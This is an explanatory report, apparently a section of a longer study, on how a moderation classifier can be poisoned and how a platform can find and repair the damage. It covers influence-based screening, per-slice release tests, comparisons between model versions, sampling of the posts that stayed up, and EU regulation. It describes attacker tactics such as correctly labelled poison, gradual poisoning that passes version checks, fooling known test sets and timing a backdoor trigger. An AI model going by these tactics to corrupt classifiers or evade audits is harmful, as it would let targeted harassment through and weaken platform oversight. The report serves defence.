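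Suppose a test post has gradient (2, 1) and two training posts have gradients (3, −1) and (0.2, 0.1). TracIn's dot products are 5 and 0.5, so the first training post looks ten times as influential as the second. The cosine similarities are 0.71 and 1, which rank the second post higher.

One test of the method used a text attack with 50 poisoned examples among about 67,000 sentences from film reviews. The method identified the attacked sentence almost perfectly. Removing the most influential examples until the sentence's classification changed back eliminated 99.6% of the poison and only 0.02% of the clean data, about 13 sentences. Accuracy on other sentences rose slightly.

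This is the best evidence that a defender can find a narrow attack without knowing its target in advance. But the items the defender chooses to examine must include one that the attack targets. If the targeted harassment makes up 0.1% of posts, a random sample needs about 3,000 posts for a 95% chance of including one. Someone also has to recognise that the model has misclassified it.

Normalisation makes part of this task easier because the defender can start from any post of the affected kind, which should lead back to the same poisoned examples. In a speech recognition test with many targets, removing the examples behind a single target reduced the attack's overall success from 100% to between 4.7% and 6.5%.

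However, normalisation may also violate the method's main assumption. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the method can fail if poisoned examples are too common to be outliers, for instance 10% of the data, or if they have no more influence than clean ones. An attacker who wants to normalise a kind of harassment may need most of the examples about it to be poisoned, each with a modest effect. These examples would then look more like ordinary opinion than outliers. No one has published a test of the method against this kind of attack on a moderation classifier.

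### Poison with correct labels

Poisoned examples with correct labels are the hardest to remove, even when a check finds them. In an image attack that used such examples, Hammoudeh and Lowd's method ranked the attack's target first about three times out of four, but the clean-up removed only 59% to 65% of the poisoned images, compared with nearly all the poisoned text. Removing that many was still enough to correct the model's classification of the image they examined.

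A platform reviewer who opened the flagged examples would see harmless posts with correct labels, and couldn't tell from the text whether a friendly use of a nickname came from an attacker or an ordinary user. The best remaining evidence is the source of the posts, such as a burst of similar posts from linked accounts, but a patient attacker can avoid creating such a pattern.

A contribution limit is less destructive than deleting such posts, because it reduces the weight of a busy source without anyone having to decide whether its posts are poison. If the posts are spread over many accounts, the remedy is still to add harmful posts that use the same words, which a platform can do without proving there was an attack.

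## Finding a poisoned model through testing and monitoring

Screening will let some poisoned examples through, especially correctly labelled ones. The fourth premise is that a model trained on them passes the checks before release. That depends largely on whether the platform looks at one overall score or many separate ones.

### Why overall scores mislead

A test set might contain 1,000 harmful posts, 20 of which belong to one slice, a subset of the data that shares a topic, language, community or type of harm. In this example, an attacker has taught the new model to accept posts from that slice.

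| | Old model catches | New model catches |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted slice (20 posts) | 18 (90%) | 2 (10%) |
| Other harmful posts (980) | 882 (90%) | 882 (90%) |
| All harmful posts (1,000) | 900 (90%) | 884 (88.4%) |

The new model misses nearly all of the targeted harassment, but its overall recall is only 1.6 percentage points lower. Even that small drop may not show, because retraining usually improves a classifier on some other kinds of posts. If the new model caught 16 more of the other 980 posts, it would catch 900 in total, the same as the old model.

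Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, changes even less because most posts are acceptable. If the test set also contains 9,000 acceptable posts, the same collapse lowers accuracy by 0.16 points. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a deliberately crude keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments but was nearly 95% accurate, compared with 94.1% for a filter that removed nothing.

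### Tests for each slice

Bursztein recommends collecting a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, and launching a new classifier only if it classifies them correctly. This test set would immediately expose the collapse shown in the table, provided that someone reads the results for each slice separately.

Smaller declines are harder to detect. If a platform tests each slice with 20 randomly chosen posts and raises an alarm when the model catches 14 or fewer, a slice whose recall is still 90% will set off a false alarm about 1% of the time. A platform that tests 15 kinds of harm in 24 languages has 360 slices, so it would get about four false alarms with every release. An attack that lowered recall on one slice to 70% would set off the alarm only 58% of the time.

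If the platform tested 100 harmful posts per slice and raised an alarm whenever the model caught 80 or fewer, it would average less than one false alarm per release and detect the same attack 99% of the time. The test would require 36,000 labelled harmful posts. An expert team that produces 300 labels a week would need more than two years to label them, so most platforms will have to concentrate on the slices where a failure would do the most damage.

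The labels in the test set have to come from people the attacker can't influence. In the earlier case of 70 falsely labelled posts against 40 honest ones, a platform might split its data at random into training and test sets, which would then contain about the same mix. On these posts, a poisoned model that accepts all the harassment would agree with about 64% of the test labels and score higher than a model that correctly flags it, which would agree with about 36%.

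Slices also have to be narrow enough to reveal the attack. If an attacker trains the model to accept one insulting nickname, its score on the harassment slice may barely change because, as with the overall score, few of the test examples contain that nickname.

### When the attacker knows the test

Release tests become weaker as an attacker learns what is in them. Suppose the attacker knows 15 of the 20 posts in a slice and keeps the model's verdicts on them normal, while recall on other posts of that kind falls to 10%. The model would then catch about 14 of the 20, which a healthy model sometimes does too. If the attacker knows all 20, the test shows no decline. An attacker who knows only which slices the platform tests could still target one that it doesn't test.

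The same thing can happen without an attacker if test posts leak into the training data and the model memorises them. A platform should therefore search its training data for copies of the test posts and limit who can read the test set. It should also replace some of the test posts regularly, but keep others unchanged so that it can compare results over several years.

### Comparing versions on the same posts

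A platform can look for damage by running the old and new models on the same posts and examining the decisions that changed. This way, it doesn't have to choose in advance which subsets of posts to test. Bursztein suggests a dark launch, in which the new model scores live traffic but has no effect on it, or a backtest on past data. He also mentions A/B testing on a fraction of the traffic, though a poisoned model would let harmful posts through during the test.

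Out of a million posts, the new model might accept 2,000 that the old one flagged, including 80 that contain the harassment the attacker wanted to get through. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 2,000 at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one of the 80. If the 100 posts were drawn from the whole million, the chance would be less than 1%. Many of the other changes will be improvements, such as accepting jokes that the old model wrongly flagged, so the reviewer should look for groups of similar mistakes rather than count changes. Sorting the 2,000 posts by topic or wording would make such a group easier to spot.

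Comparing a new model with the old one finds nothing if the old model already accepted the harassment, which makes gradual poisoning a particular problem. If each retraining lowers recall on a slice by three percentage points, ten retrainings lower it from 90% to 60%. On a slice of 100 posts, each new model catches about three fewer than the last, which is easy to dismiss as ordinary variation. A rule that allows a drop of up to five points per release would probably approve most or all of the ten models.

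Comparing the final model with a trusted version from before the attack reveals a loss of about 30 catches. A fixed minimum also works because it doesn't change when the model does. An alarm for anything below 80 catches would probably stop the fourth release, which makes about 78.

However, the trusted version gets out of date. It wasn't trained on recent slang or policy changes, so over time it disagrees with newer models more often for legitimate reasons, which makes suspicious disagreements harder to find. A platform can adopt a more recent version as its standard, but only after auditing it more thoroughly than a normal release, since any poison in that version would become part of the standard.

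### Sampling the posts that stayed up

The posts a live model removes provide no information about the ones it misses. If the model stops catching a kind of harassment, the number of removals falls, just as it would if people stopped posting it. Wei and colleagues point out that removal counts combine the effects of the amount of harmful content, the strictness of enforcement and changes in policy.

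Appeals don't help much in finding a poisoned model either. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* tries to explain, using Meta's published figures, why the company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Successful appeals more than doubled as well, which suggests that Meta wrongly removed more posts, but not everyone appeals, so the figures don't give an error rate. Appeals reveal even less about missed harassment, because the person who posted it has no reason to complain that it stayed up.

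People therefore have to read a sample of allowed posts. If a share p of these posts is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful post, a reviewer has to read about 3/p randomly chosen posts, where p is the fraction of posts that are harmful. If one post in 10,000 is harmful, that is 30,000 posts, or 250 hours of reading at 30 seconds each.

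The platform can't tell from one such post whether the problem is growing. If the rate doubles to two in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 posts will contain six harmful ones on average instead of three. But even at the old rate, about one sample in twelve would contain six or more. To measure the original rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to find about 96 harmful posts, which means reading nearly a million posts.

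### Disagreement with a second model

Reviewers can use a separately trained model to choose which allowed posts to check. Suppose that a million allowed posts contain 100 harmful ones, and that the second model flags 10,000 posts, including 80 of the harmful ones. Reviewers who read flagged posts at random need only about 370 for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, compared with about 30,000 if they sample from all the allowed posts. More than 99% of the flagged posts are false alarms, so removing them automatically would be a mistake.

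The second model has to be trained on independent data, not just designed differently. Bursztein describes how Gmail combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other techniques, so that a spammer has to get past all of them at once. This protects well against evasion, but different kinds of classifier trained on the same false labels may well learn the same errors. Better candidates are a version of the model from before the suspected attack, or a policy-reading model from another company that was never trained on the platform's decisions.

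Looking only at disagreements can find harmful posts but can't measure how many there are, because it ignores everything that both models accept. Wei and colleagues solve this with stratified sampling:

1. A second classifier scores the allowed posts.
2. The platform sorts them by score into bins of equal size.
3. People label a small random sample from each bin.
4. The platform labels more posts from the bins where the first samples leave the most uncertainty.
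5. It averages the results, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all the posts.

Because people make the final decisions, a poor classifier increases the number of labels needed but doesn't bias the estimate. Even a poisoned second classifier would leave the estimate right on average, though a small sample could easily miss the problem. If that classifier scored all 100 harmful posts as harmless, and reviewers read 500 of the 990,000 posts with low scores, they would have a 5% chance of seeing at least one of them.

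The measured savings are smaller than those in the example with 370 posts. When Wei and colleagues tried the method on comments from six Reddit communities, it reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The personal attacks they were looking for made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments, so random sampling already worked fairly well. An overall estimate also requires labels from the unpromising bins, which someone who only wants to find a mistake can skip.

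Their results also support scoring each community separately, because an average across Reddit would have hidden the difference between communities. Moderators had removed at most 10% of the personal attacks in the politics community and at most 84% in the legal advice community. Both figures are upper limits because the researchers counted every removed comment as a personal attack.

### User reports as a warning

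User reports cost the platform little to collect, and they come from people who understand the context. A sudden rise in reports about posts the model accepted on one topic is worth investigating, even if the model has failed no tests. But reports are a biased sample. People in a group that enjoys a kind of harassment rarely report it, and Wei and colleagues warn that anyone can flag content without good reason or even with malicious intent. An attacker may also have used reports to poison the model.

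User reports lose most of their value for finding a poisoned model if that model decides which ones to uphold, since it will reject correct reports about the content it was poisoned to allow. A platform can avoid this by having people review a random share of the reports.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compiled the figures that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. The platforms took about 3,500 actions in response to such notices, only 84 of them by YouTube. Facebook alone reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative. Trusted flaggers may notice an attack on a subject they follow closely, but their notices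 are far too few to cover every slice of content.

### Why a backdoor stays silent

A model with a backdoor can pass all the release tests described above because it behaves normally unless a post contains the trigger. Adding more test posts without the trigger would not expose the backdoor.

In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) used images to test whether fixed logical rules on top of a neural network would stop a backdoor attack. The rules helped when the attacker's chosen answer contradicted them. Such rules probably can't help moderation much, because "acceptable" is always a possible verdict on a post.

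Live monitoring may detect a backdoor once someone uses the trigger. If 200 of the ten million posts in a day contain the trigger, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 45% chance of including at least one. Running a second model without the backdoor should work better, since it will flag many of the 200. An attacker who saves the trigger for one important day may still do all the intended damage before reviewers work out what the accepted posts have in common.

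### Repairing the model

Bursztein advises companies to prepare and test an incident response process before they need it. The process should include a way to delay or halt processing while engineers debug the classifier, and a list of whom to call. Halting a platform's moderation altogether would do more harm than most poisoning, so the platform needs another model it can switch to.

The last good model may not be the previous version. If the platform has kept its old models, it can run the tests for the affected slice on them to find out when recall fell. With 64 versions, repeatedly halving the range takes six rounds of testing. After gradual poisoning, the last good model may be many versions old and unable to recognise recent slang. The platform could then run both models for a while and send a post to reviewers if either one flags it. This restores the lost protection and keeps what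 the new model has learned, but produces more false positives.

The platform should next use the origin records to isolate the suspect source. It should keep that source's examples out of training while it investigates, but it shouldn't delete them, because they are evidence and some may come from honest users. Tighter contribution limits can slow a second attempt in the meantime.

Retraining has to start from a model that never saw the poisoned data, since clean data may weaken a backdoor only slowly.

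The platform also has to trace what the poisoned model produced while it was live. Posts it accepted may have entered the training set as examples of acceptable content, and the platform may have trained smaller models on its scores. Reviewers should then label more examples of the affected kind, using some for training and keeping others for the reference test set.

Finally, the platform has to recheck the posts that the poisoned model allowed. Suppose the model was live for 60 days on a platform with ten million posts a day, and 60,000 of the 600 million posts were the targeted harassment. A repaired model that catches 90% of the harassment and wrongly flags 0.1% of other posts would flag 54,000 harmful posts and about 600,000 acceptable ones. If the platform rechecks only posts on the affected topic, and these are 1% of the total, the false alarms fall to about 6,000. Reviewers would then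 have about 60,000 posts to read instead of 654,000, and nine in ten would be harassment.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's DSA already requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission, the general reporting duty began on 17 February 2024. Small companies are mostly exempt, while very large platforms must report every six months and break the figures down by official EU language.

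The law itself doesn't define accuracy, and Davy is only partly right to argue that the rules on the format of the reports didn't fix this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system, such as each classifier. But the figures are "for automatically removed content", which is an odd basis for recall, since removed content doesn't include the posts a system missed. Platforms have to explain their method but can largely choose it.

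The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the results, some of which are hard to believe:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

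YouTube's figures, taken literally, mean that its automated systems caught about three in every 2,000 pieces of violating user content and were 98.9% accurate. The companies are probably counting different things, so the table is a poor guide to which platform moderates best. Facebook and Instagram broke down their figures for all 24 official languages and X did so for seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead.

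Even perfect reports of this kind would seldom reveal a narrow attack. They average over six months and need not give separate figures for each kind of harm. They also come out up to two months after the period ends, so an attack that began on 1 July might not affect a published number until the end of February.

Another part of the same regulation may be more useful. It requires platforms to report how much violating content users see, for example as a share of all views. Platforms can't estimate this from removals alone, so they have a reason to sample the posts that stayed up.

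### Whether the AI Act covers moderation models

The EU's AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, in which attackers manipulate the training data. High-risk systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Both duties would suit a moderation classifier, but they apply only to high-risk systems.

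They also don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with a listed high-risk use and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws.

Ordinary content moderation appears to fall outside the high-risk category even then. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of stand-alone uses as exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, but does not include moderating a social platform. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so adding or removing human reviewers does not change it.

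Elections are the most likely exception. The list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but the draft guidelines exclude general recommender systems that happen to affect political opinions. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by EPD, a European network of democracy organisations, proposes that the Commission include moderation and recommender systems tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. Even if the Commission accepts this proposal, the list would probably not cover a classifier that only enforces rules against harassment. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

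Language models that moderate posts may come under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which sets duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish these duties from those in Article 15. The Article 55 duties fall on the company that develops the model. They wouldn't oblige a platform to protect the labels it uses to tune that model or the past decisions it puts in the prompt.

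For now, the DSA's risk assessments are the most promising place to address poisoning. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services, including their moderation systems, and Davy suggests using these assessments to press for better evidence that moderation works. A regulator could ask for recall by slice and the results of sampling allowed posts before the AI Act applies.
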